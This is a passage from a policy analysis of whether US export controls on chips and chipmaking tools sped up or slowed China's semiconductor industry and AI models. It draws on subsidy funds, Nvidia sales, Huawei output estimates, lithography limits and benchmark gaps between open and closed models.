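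Three data points are too few to choose between these baselines. A growth rate calculated from two funds fits them perfectly, so we can't tell how far a third would normally stray from it. Small changes in the inputs also change the result a great deal. In July 2014 Digitimes reported that the government was planning a fund of 120 billion yuan, less than it eventually raised. If we start from 120 billion, the same method projects 347 billion for 2024, and the unexplained 13 percent disappears. If the 2019 fund had been a tenth smaller, the unexplained share would have been 29 percent.

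Registered capital also differs from yearly spending. Tom's Hardware gives the funds' periods as 2014–2018, 2019–2024 and 2025–2040. If each fund's capital were spread evenly over its period, the newest would provide 21.5 billion yuan a year, less than the first fund's 27.7 billion. Investment funds usually commit most of their capital early, so the real rate is probably higher, but a fund 2.5 times as large may not spend 2.5 times as much each year. The three totals also leave out provincial funds, tax relief and companies' own spending.

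Fortune suggested in 2024 that American pressure could be motivating Beijing to invest more, and gave the success of local chip firms as another possible reason. A larger fund would make sense because of that success alone, since more companies could by then use the money.

### Growth before and after the controls

Research spending by Allen's eight toolmakers is a better data series than the funds because it covers many years and measures what companies spent. It was already growing rapidly three years before the ZTE case, so the recent controls cannot have started that growth. The launch of Made in China 2025 is an obvious possible cause.

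The same series does not show that the controls added nothing. Growth rates tend to fall as companies get larger. If a toolmaker adds 10 million yuan to its research budget each year, the budget doubles when it goes from 10 to 20 million but grows by only a quarter when it goes from 40 to 50 million. Growth would probably have slowed after such a fast start, and the controls may have kept it from slowing more. The figures are consistent with this, and also with a boom that would have continued without the controls.

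Firms such as Yangtze Memory changed their plans before any ban reached them, which makes the comparison harder still. Suppose a company would have spent 100 a year on domestic tools without the controls. Fear of a ban raises this to 130, and the ban itself raises it to 150. Comparing the years just before and after the ban would show an effect of 20, although the threat and the ban together added 50.

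Stockpiling causes the opposite error. If a company that normally spends 100 a year on foreign tools buys 30 worth of next year's tools early, it spends 130 in the year before the ban and 70 in the year after. The ban appears to have cut investment by 60, although the company spent 200 over the two years, the same as it would have without the ban. According to CSIS, Huawei built up several years' supply of American chips before Washington closed the loopholes, so the effect can be large. The years from 2018 to 2022 contain both kinds of anticipation, which makes them a poor baseline for the controls that followed.

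Chinese investment may also have influenced American policy. King & Spalding described China's chip subsidies as aggressive in August 2016, almost two years before the ZTE case. If the size of China's subsidy plans helped persuade Washington to impose controls, heavy investment would accompany heavy controls even if the controls had no effect on it.

### Industries that advanced without controls

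Allen cites solar cells and electric cars as industries in which China rose without American controls. In solar power, China came to dominate production of both the cells and the machines that make them. In electric cars, foreign companies contributed directly. Tesla made a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018. By 2024 its Shanghai factory bought more than 95 percent of its parts locally, according to a Chinese state newspaper that Allen quotes in the CSIS study. The same suppliers now serve Tesla's Chinese competitors, which have also hired many of Tesla's early employees.

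These cases show that Beijing and Chinese companies will invest heavily in an industry without being denied anything. They also weaken the idea that foreign sales keep domestic competitors small. But they don't show how much the controls added to investment in chips, because an industry that grows quickly without a stimulus can still grow faster with one.

People also pick out solar cells and electric cars because those industries succeeded. A fairer approach would be to compare all the megaprojects of the 2006 programme, including large aircraft and new drugs, to see whether those that faced foreign restrictions attracted more money than the rest. Even then the two groups would differ, because governments tend to restrict the technologies that are hardest to make and most useful to armed forces, and Beijing has its own reasons to spend more on those.

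Comparing segments within the chip industry avoids some of this. A 2024 review by Bernstein, which Allen cites, found that China would probably beat its Made in China 2025 targets in chip design and manufacturing but might miss them in tools and materials. Allen concludes that technical and market complexity predicts progress in each segment better than the severity of the controls does. He adds that China did not devote the most resources to the segments under the strictest controls. This is evidence against a simple link between denial and investment, but investment in tools could have been lower without the controls.

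### Spending elsewhere and the AI boom

Other governments were also investing heavily in chips. The United States, which was imposing the controls, passed its own CHIPS Act in 2022, and Fortune described China's 2024 fund as roughly equal in size to the American programme. South Korea, which had not been cut off from advanced chips or tools, announced a $19 billion plan on 23 May 2024, according to Caixin Global (2024), one day before China registered its $47.5 billion fund. South Korea's economy is about a tenth the size of China's, so its plan was roughly four times as large in proportion. This ratio is crude because governments count loans, tax relief and investments differently.

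If large chip subsidies were common in countries that were not denied technology, China would probably have increased its own without the controls. But American subsidies were partly a response to China, and South Korea had to compete with both countries. Without the controls, all three might have spent less on chips, in which case comparing China with the other two would understate the controls' effect.

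An upturn in Chinese AI investment in 2023 would look much the same whether US chip controls or ChatGPT had caused it. Washington imposed its country-wide controls on 7 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Companies everywhere then began buying AI chips in much larger quantities.

Recent orders show how strong the commercial motive is. Reuters reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. At list price the cards would cost over $35 billion, almost three quarters of the capital of the 2024 chip fund. The three private companies were clearly not ordering American hardware for the sake of self-reliance. They wanted compute to serve their customers, and without the controls they would presumably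 have spent the money on better Nvidia chips.

The boom and the controls can also reinforce each other, in which case the share due to each depends on how it is measured. Suppose spending on domestic AI chips would be 100 with neither. The boom alone would raise it to 160, because some of the new demand goes to Chinese chips. The controls alone would raise it to 120. Together they would raise it to 220, because customers want many more chips and cannot buy enough foreign ones. Removing only the controls would then cut spending by 60, and removing only the boom would cut it by 100. The two cuts add up to 160, more than the total increase of 120, because the 40 that required both causes is counted twice.

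One should judge the policy taking the boom as given, since it would have come with or without the controls. In this example, the controls then account for 60 of the additional 120, or half. They would account for only 20 if one started from a world without the boom. Both figures are correct, but only the 60 measures what Washington would have changed by leaving the controls out.

### Huang's dependence argument

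The controls have also loosened at times, which offers another test. If denial drives China's pursuit of self-reliance, restoring sales might weaken it. Jensen Huang made the best-known case for this while he ran Nvidia. Nvidia announced that he resigned as president, chief executive and director on 12 November 2026, and that Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reported that he had offered to come back but that the board did not intend to reinstate him.

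Huang set out the argument in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AI developers write software for one family of chips, and moving it to another takes time and effort. Huang said that half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that they will keep improving software that runs best on American hardware as long as they can buy Nvidia's chips. If they cannot, he argued, Huawei gains a large protected market, Chinese developers adapt their models to its chips, and other countries that adopt those models buy Chinese chips too. He said that forcing Nvidia out of China had "accelerated their chip industry".

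Patel objected that China bought plenty of Teslas and iPhones and still built its own cars and phones. Huang replied that "we are not a car", because programmers can't switch chips as easily as drivers switch car brands. Patel answered that American AI companies already run their models on several kinds of chip. Huang conceded that this was possible but said it took a lot of work. The evidence on this point is mixed. Large AI firms can afford to switch, and a company that expects to lose its supplier has a strong reason to pay for it. Smaller developers are more likely to stay with the chips they know.

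Patel also found a tension in Huang's position. Selling China chips makes little difference if it can make enough for itself, but if it can't, American chips add to its compute and help it build stronger models. Huang accepted that sales would "send them compute" and answered "So what?", since American firms would benefit. His argument is therefore mainly about localisation, and gives a reason to think that denial speeds up the replacement of American chips. It does not show that denial brings stronger Chinese AI sooner, because sales could slow China's chip industry while speeding up its AI.

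In a study for CSIS, Allen disputes that Chinese investment depends on what Americans are willing to sell. He argues that if the United States offered China unlimited nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards, because it would never trust the offer to last. Allen admits the example is extreme, and companies buy most AI chips for commercial reasons that don't apply to submarines. But it does fit a government that considers chips a matter of national security, as the 2015 roadmap described them.

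### What happened when Washington eased the controls

Chinese officials had already summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 when Washington approved the chip in August 2025, and they then discouraged companies from buying it. In October Huang said that Nvidia was "100% out of China" and that its market share there had fallen to zero, according to Fortune (2025). He must have meant current sales, because Hutong Research estimated Nvidia's share for the whole year at 55 percent.

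The H200 was a more serious test because it is a much stronger chip. By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy it, but Beijing then required its own approval for each purchase. A US trade official told Congress in July that only a very small quantity had shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, though the US allowed up to 100,000 per company. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which lacks the electrical power to run them.

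By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting there. According to a July report cited by Reuters, Chinese officials had told companies that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training models but should favour Chinese chips for running them. Total approvals could be fewer than 200,000. If each of the ten licensed companies could buy 100,000 chips, China would admit less than a fifth of what the US would allow. These figures come from unnamed sources, but reports from several months show the same pattern.

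On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the latest quarter and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The company also left such sales out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The halt alone could reflect a decision in Beijing, in Washington or at Nvidia. The preceding months are more informative because the American side was trying to sell then. The head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

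Huang was right that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips. They bought H200s through intermediaries, and by the end of October a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing also seems to have shared his view that relying on Nvidia chips holds back Chinese ones, since officials would otherwise have had little reason to ration Nvidia chips during a shortage.

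But he had assumed that customers would decide whether to buy. Sales can preserve dependence only if the buyer's government permits them, and in 2025 and 2026 Beijing mostly did not. So an American offer to resume sales no longer restores the market that existed before the controls, at least while Beijing keeps its current policy.

### Old strategy or change of mind

Beijing may have limited H200 imports because it was following its 2015 strategy of replacing imports as soon as domestic products could take their place. Or it may have concluded from the controls that American supplies were unsafe, and still thought so after the controls were eased. We would expect Beijing to limit H200 imports under either explanation, so the limits don't show which one is right.

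The earlier example of a chip factory shows why a company may keep using a domestic tool after the risk that made it switch has fallen. In that example, the factory should switch to the domestic tool when it puts the yearly risk of losing its foreign supplier above 2.5 percent. Suppose a ban on another company raises its estimate from 1 percent to 10, and a later easing lowers it to 6. The factory still prefers the domestic tool. If practice has meanwhile cut the yearly cost of using that tool from $5 million to $2 million, the factory would return to the foreign supplier only if the risk fell below 1 percent. The Chinese government has little reason to estimate the risk that low, since Washington banned the H20, then approved it for a share of the proceeds, and then approved a better chip under revocable licences.

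Before the controls, Beijing did not stop companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, which dominated the Chinese market. This does not show that Beijing later changed its mind about imports, because there were few good Chinese AI chips to protect at the time. A government that had always planned to import chips until it had an alternative would have done the same.

Beijing's willingness to accept a shortage is more revealing. The H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips have yet to match, according to Reuters, and Chinese firms need more compute than they can get. By keeping the H200 out, Beijing slows Chinese AI work now in return for a stronger chip industry later. Protecting a young industry ordinarily requires this kind of sacrifice, as when Napoleon's blockade protected French cotton spinners, so the decision is also compatible with the old strategy. But the slowdown would have been much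 harder to justify if Washington had never shown that it was prepared to cut China off. Beijing probably wanted to replace American chips before the controls, and the controls made it willing to sacrifice more to do so.

A cleaner test would need a strategic technology that China could always buy freely and had learned to make nearly as well as foreign companies. If Beijing blocked imports of that technology too, the old strategy would be a better explanation than the controls. Cars come close, but Beijing let Tesla build a factory in Shanghai, perhaps because a foreign company that trains local suppliers helps domestic industry in a way that imported chips do not.

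## What happened to Chinese chipmaking

Beijing is turning away American chips, betting that Chinese factories can soon make enough good ones. The bet depends heavily on lithography, where denial has been most complete. According to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), no EUV machine has gone to China since the Dutch government began restricting them in 2019. Chinese chipmakers use older machines, nearly all of them Dutch, as a partial substitute.

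### Printing 7-nanometre chips without EUV

Light blurs at the edges of a pattern, so a lithography machine cannot print lines as close together as a designer might like. In a single exposure, the smallest distance at which lines can repeat is

smallest spacing = 0.5 × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. China's best machines are immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools, which have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Their wavelength is 193 nanometres and their aperture 1.35, so the limit is about 71 nanometres. A standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, has a limit of about 20. Both do somewhat worse in practice.

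"7 nanometres" is the name of a chip generation, not the size of any part of the chip. The tightest wiring in such a chip repeats about every 40 nanometres, which is too close for one immersion exposure. Factories get round this with multi-patterning, in which they print every second line, then shift the pattern and print the lines in between. This halves the smallest spacing they can print, to about 36 nanometres. At 5 nanometres the wiring repeats about every 30 nanometres, so more layers need three or four exposures, and each must line up almost perfectly with the last.

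TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with immersion machines in 2018 and then moved to EUV. SMIC sold its first in 2022 and has had to keep using immersion machines. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) described SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometres for years. An industry publication reported in December 2025 that SMIC had begun volume production at 5 nanometres. But *American Affairs* found no clear proof of this from dismantled products, and noted rumours in China that the real 5-nanometre chips came from TSMC through intermediaries.

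Fedasiuk and Torres estimate the extra work in a longer study for the American Enterprise Institute, *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026). A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a factory without EUV must do each of the most critical ones, about a dozen, two to four times. That adds 12 to 36 exposures, or 15 to 45 percent. They estimate that Chinese factories need 1.5 to 2 times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC does. The increase in hours is probably larger than the increase in exposures because many of the other steps run on simpler machines.

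The extra exposures also lower the yield, the share of chips that work. The study puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre process at 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. If the cost figure is per wafer and 80 percent of TSMC's chips work, each working SMIC chip costs about six times as much at the 20 percent yield. A subsidy can cover that cost, but SMIC still gets fewer working chips from each wafer.

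Low yields hurt AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are larger. Suppose 80 percent of phone processors with an area of one square centimetre work. If faults fall at random, only 0.8^7, or 21 percent, of AI chips with an area of seven square centimetres would work. Designers can recover some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts.

### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Huawei's 2025 output is a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick estimated it at 200,000 AI chips, but he was responsible for the controls and a low figure suited him. The American Enterprise Institute study says Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000, but most contained dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip package) from TSMC. According to AI Frontiers, a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC until 2024. As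 that stock runs out, Huawei's 2026 output becomes a better test of what SMIC can make.

The most widely quoted estimate for 2026 comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that converts chips of different strengths into equivalents of the B300, a leading Nvidia chip. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee in June that the institute expected 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei and 6.89 million from the United States. Huawei would make 0.9 to 2.3 percent as much computing capacity as the United States. The American total covers chips designed by Nvidia and other companies, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

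The estimate is a forecast from October 2025, and nobody has published a count to check it against. The institute made it for a paper on whether to sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip. Such a sale matters more if Huawei makes few chips. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, was asking Congress for tighter controls. The American Enterprise Institute study also gives 1 to 2 percent, but this may well be the same estimate.

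Other figures count chips or dies, so the table converts them. It assumes that an accelerator (a finished AI chip) contains two dies, as Huawei's 910C does, and uses a finding, cited by Feith, that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The finding comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose article *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls.

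| Basis for 2026 | Accelerators | B300-equivalents | Share of the American total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress forecast | not given | 62,000–160,000 | 0.9–2.3% |
| Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies, from the American Enterprise Institute | 800,000 | 100,000–160,000 | 1.5–2.3% |
| CFR's "very aggressive" assumption | 2 million | 250,000–400,000 | 3.6–5.8% |
| American Affairs' upper figure of 3 million dies, all Chinese designers | 1.5 million | 190,000–300,000 | 2.7–4.4% |

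Even if each of the 3 million dies became a separate accelerator as strong as Huawei's best, the total would be less than 9 percent of the American total. The people who made these estimates disagree about how well the controls work, but Huawei is far behind in all of their estimates.

American Affairs' figure of 3 million dies seems low given the capacity the same article forecasts. Its author, Paul Triolo, expects Chinese factories to be able to process close to 100,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026. At 30 good dies per wafer, one month at that rate would yield 3 million dies, and a full year would yield 36 million. Triolo does say that output could be much higher if SMIC used all its advanced tools for AI chips, and phone processors take up a good deal of its capacity. Still, the difference is so large that either the capacity estimate is too high or something other than wafers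 limits Huawei's output.

### Weaker chips and scarce memory

A shortage of memory probably explains part of the difference. The United States placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker yet produces it in volume. Huawei ships chips with memory it designed itself but has not said who makes that memory. It has told some customers to find their own memory, and smugglers bring in foreign memory through Hong Kong, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026).

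High-bandwidth memory is hard to make because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each layer goes on correctly 95 percent of the time, 66 percent of eight-layer stacks work, but only 54 percent of twelve-layer ones. Triolo expects the Chinese memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) to produce mostly older types in 2026. He warns that forecasters often overstate future supply because they count wafers instead of finished stacks that customers have accepted.

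Each accelerator needs both a processor and memory. If Huawei has processors for a million accelerators but memory for 600,000, it can finish only 600,000. Improving SMIC's processor yield or giving it more money would then add nothing until more memory arrived.

Huawei has raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60 percent and blamed tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins of Samsung* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in February 2027 Huawei will present a memory design with a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as the current standard. The design suggests that Huawei's engineers are strong, but it doesn't show that a Chinese factory can make the memory in volume.

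The chips have improved slowly. Feith says that the Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in early 2026, still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. McGuire noted that Huawei's 2026 chip would, under the company's plans, be weaker than its best earlier one. He suggested that SMIC might be struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Another possible reason is that Huawei redesigned the chip around its own memory and accepted a weaker processor to improve supply.

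McGuire expected Nvidia's lead to grow to 17 times by 2027, but he wrote before Huawei changed its plans. In September 2026, Huawei split its next generation, the Ascend 960, into two chips and moved the training version, the 960DT, forward by three quarters. It also admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, 2.4 times that of the Ascend 950, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Huawei says that each generation doubles the computing power of the last. If it delivers on time, the gap during most of 2027 may be smaller than McGuire forecast.

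Huawei also compensates for weak chips by linking many of them, and plans clusters of up to 100,000 chips. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst, argues that such systems are narrowing the effective gap. That may be true for a single customer, but linking chips does little for China's total supply of computing power. If a Huawei chip has a fifth of the power of an Nvidia chip, Huawei needs five sets of dies and memory to match one Nvidia chip, and it is short of both.

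### SMIC with the machines it ordered

Chinese chipmaking has clearly advanced under denial, but it is harder to tell where it would be otherwise. In a July 2025 assessment for AI Frontiers, Chris Miller wrote that without the controls SMIC might now be a close second to TSMC, which would put it far ahead of Samsung and Intel in advanced AI chips. Allen, who used to work on AI at the US Defense Department, thinks it possible that Chinese chipmakers would be "at or near parity" with the world's leaders. He considers the controls on chipmaking tools the most important ones, and says SMIC ordered an EUV machine in April 2018.

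Miller's assumption that SMIC would have bought many more machines is plausible. Chinese buyers made up 70 percent of ASML's immersion machine sales in 2024, so they were clearly willing to pay for whatever lithography machines they could get. SMIC would also have had expert help. Until October 2022, foreign toolmakers could help Chinese customers install machines and solve problems on advanced production lines, and industry sources told Allen that some toolmakers developed advanced processes for them under contract.

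It is less certain that SMIC would have used the machines well. Samsung and Intel could buy EUV machines throughout and still fell behind TSMC. SMIC was also late with 7-nanometre chips, which did not require EUV. TSMC was making them for Huawei in 2018, and SMIC sold its first in 2022. The EUV ban can't explain most of that delay, although SMIC's place on the Entity List from December 2020 may explain some of it. Since SMIC was four years behind on chips it could make with immersion machines, it probably would not have matched TSMC at the next generations by 2025, even with EUV.

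The counterfactual also depends on which other controls are removed. Huawei would have been SMIC's natural customer for advanced chips only because Washington had cut Huawei off from TSMC. Without any controls, Huawei could have kept buying from TSMC, and SMIC would have had to compete with TSMC for its orders. If Washington had lifted only the EUV ban, SMIC would still have needed a licence to make chips for Huawei with American technology.

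Allen's evidence is stronger for Huawei than for SMIC. Huawei launched a 7-nanometre phone processor in August 2018, within weeks of Apple's, and a 7-nanometre AI chip in mid-2019, before Nvidia had one. TSMC made both chips. With continued access to TSMC, Huawei might have stayed close to Nvidia even if SMIC progressed slowly. So second place for SMIC is plausible and parity looks unlikely, but China would very probably have had more and better AI chips without the controls.

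### Gains made with foreign machines

Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends pairing them with investment at home. This criticism is compatible with Miller's account, because a policy that delays a rival may be a poor long-term strategy without speeding up the rival's progress.

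Fedasiuk and Torres worry instead that the controls are too loose. They wrote in July 2026 that Huawei was "on the cusp" of producing advanced AI chips by the millions. They start their calculation with the roughly 90 immersion machines that Chinese firms bought in 2024. Each machine could in theory make 2.4 million wafer passes a year, for a total of 216 million. If a 7-nanometre wafer needed 100 passes, the machines could process about 2.2 million wafers a year.

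This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the machines run day and night at top speed and make nothing else. Memory makers and factories for older chips also use immersion machines. The authors also have a reason to stress what the machines can do, since they want the United States and its allies to stop selling and servicing them.

Their evidence still shows real progress, but it came where technology was not denied. The Dutch government did not extend its controls to the full range of advanced immersion machines until September 2024, which by their account gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile. ASML's engineers still often maintain the machines in China, which need specialist service about every six months. SMIC has used foreign equipment to narrow the gap despite the EUV ban. Without the ban, it would have had less need to push multi-patterning so far.

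### Gains in domestic machines

Chinese toolmakers offer a better case for acceleration. Triolo argues that the American strategy of blocking key technologies has failed because it overcame Chinese factories' reluctance to use domestic tools. He expects that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without state support. An industry insider described the switch to him as the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". Triolo knows the industry well, though he may have a commercial interest in it. *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* lists him as a partner and head of technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy.

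Denial probably caused much of this gain by bringing the toolmakers customers. Multi-patterning also helps, because extra exposures require more etching, deposition and cleaning, the steps where domestic tools are strongest. But better Chinese etching tools do not by themselves give SMIC better chips than it could have made with foreign tools. Triolo himself says SMIC still relies on ASML's machines for 7-nanometre production.

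Lithography is the most important test. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023, has begun making immersion machines, according to a Reuters source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026). It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) judged in October that the machines were not ready for production, and counted 343 DUV machines that China relies on for advanced chipmaking. Even if all 25 new machines worked, they would increase that number by only 7 percent.

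The news still surprised some observers. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would reach commercial-scale immersion lithography in the mid-2030s (*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026)). That forecast now looks more doubtful, though it may yet prove right, since five untested machines are not commercial scale. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, an older lithography firm, claims that more than 90 percent of the key components in its chip-printing machines are domestic (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). Such machines could still print poorly, and the remaining components may include the hardest to make.

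Aishengna was founded less than a year after the October 2022 controls, which suggests that denial sped up work on the Chinese machines, although planners had wanted such machines since 2015. Chiu argues that American and allied firms also speed up that work by continuing to service equipment in China. If the machines succeed, they will at first be useful mainly as insurance against a wider ban, because Chinese factories already own better ones.

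An EUV machine would matter more. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers, using parts from older ASML machines. Triolo thinks the prototype probably produces EUV light, but says industry observers have seen no independent proof. He also found false names in the Reuters report.

Besides a light source, the machine needs extremely precise mirrors in place of lenses, because almost every material absorbs the light. Contamination can quickly spoil these mirrors. The factory also needs new light-sensitive coatings and nearly flawless masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Triolo found no Chinese supplier with a proven version of the most advanced tools for writing those masks.

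Reuters' account implied that a machine fit for mass production would not arrive before 2030. Triolo thinks it could come sooner, partly because of a claim by some insiders, which he calls unverified, that the toolmaker SiCarrier has had a prototype for a year. The 2015 roadmap had also set 2030 as the date for producing EUV machines, so a machine that year would only meet a goal set before the controls. But China has missed similar goals, and without the ban it would have had less reason to hurry, so denial has probably brought forward the first Chinese EUV machine. However, SMIC was due to receive a Dutch one in 2019, so denial will have delayed China's use of EUV by about a decade.

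### A rising share of a smaller supply

Domestic chips are taking over the Chinese market. TrendForce projected that their share of AI chip sales would reach 50 percent in 2026, according to CSIS, and analysts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect it to go much higher. A rising share need not mean a larger supply, as an earlier example showed. Even fast growth at domestic factories may not make up for the lost foreign chips if the domestic ones are weaker. Suppose a foreign chip does five times as much computing as a domestic one:

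| | Before denial | After denial |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips, 5 units of compute each | 1,000 | 100 |
| Domestic chips, 1 unit each | 200 | 900 |
| Domestic share of chips | 17% | 90% |
| Total compute | 5,200 | 1,400 |

Domestic output has more than quadrupled, but the country has 73 percent less new compute. Shares measured in money can mislead further. If foreign and domestic sales are equal and domestic sellers raise prices by 60 percent, as Huawei did with the 950DT, the domestic share rises from 50 to 62 percent even though the number of chips sold hasn't changed.

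China's supply has not necessarily fallen year to year, since Huawei's output has grown and foreign chips still get in. The relevant loss is the gap between what Chinese firms have and what they could have bought, and Beijing's own choices now account for part of it. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong are at least as powerful as the H100, and so more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 950PR. Admitting them would have given Chinese firms at least three quarters as much compute as 800,000 950PRs, and would have lowered the domestic share.

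Domestic production could make a much larger difference by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates that, under strict controls, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms by then if Chinese chip output grows slowly, but only five times as much if it grows quickly.

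## What happened to Chinese AI models

Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than the difference in compute suggests. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but rates the G7 group dominant in chips and cloud computing. Critics of the controls often treat this near-parity as proof that denial has backfired. Judging that claim requires knowing how people measure the capability gap and how Chinese developers kept it small.

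### Measuring the gap in months

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. A closed model is available only through a service its developer controls. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between the two types roughly shows how far China is from the frontier.

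In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts each open-weight model's lag from the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached on 1 September 2026. Kimi was therefore 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Measured on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, the lag was 52 days.

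The gap in points swings even more. On Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch and the best closed model scored 58, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That cut the closed models' lead from 12 points to 3, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. By 4 December the lead was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Someone checking the gap could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about the controls in late October and six weeks later. Extrapolating the trend is also unreliable. Dborin, in *Prediction*, used the same look-back method to forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of three months on that date.

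Looking back in this way can also make an open model seem closer than it is, because the best closed score rises in steps. If the record jumps from 300 to 340 in one day, two open models released together later, scoring 301 and 340, get the same lag, although only the second has matched the new leader. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, an American open model from July 2024, 71 days behind, counting from the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using a different set of tests, gave Llama 86 points and GPT-4o 95.5. On those tests, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's launch.

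The research group Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time. For each day, it takes the best open model so far and finds the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. "Not clearly better" means that the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of repeated calculations with resampled test results. The average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It would have been six months under a stricter test that required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

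| Estimate | Ability tested | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

General ability shows no clear trend. Raschka's lags at release also go up and down: 71 days for Llama, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, 95 for Moonshot's K3 in the summer of 2026, and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

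In cybersecurity the gap is wider but may have narrowed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

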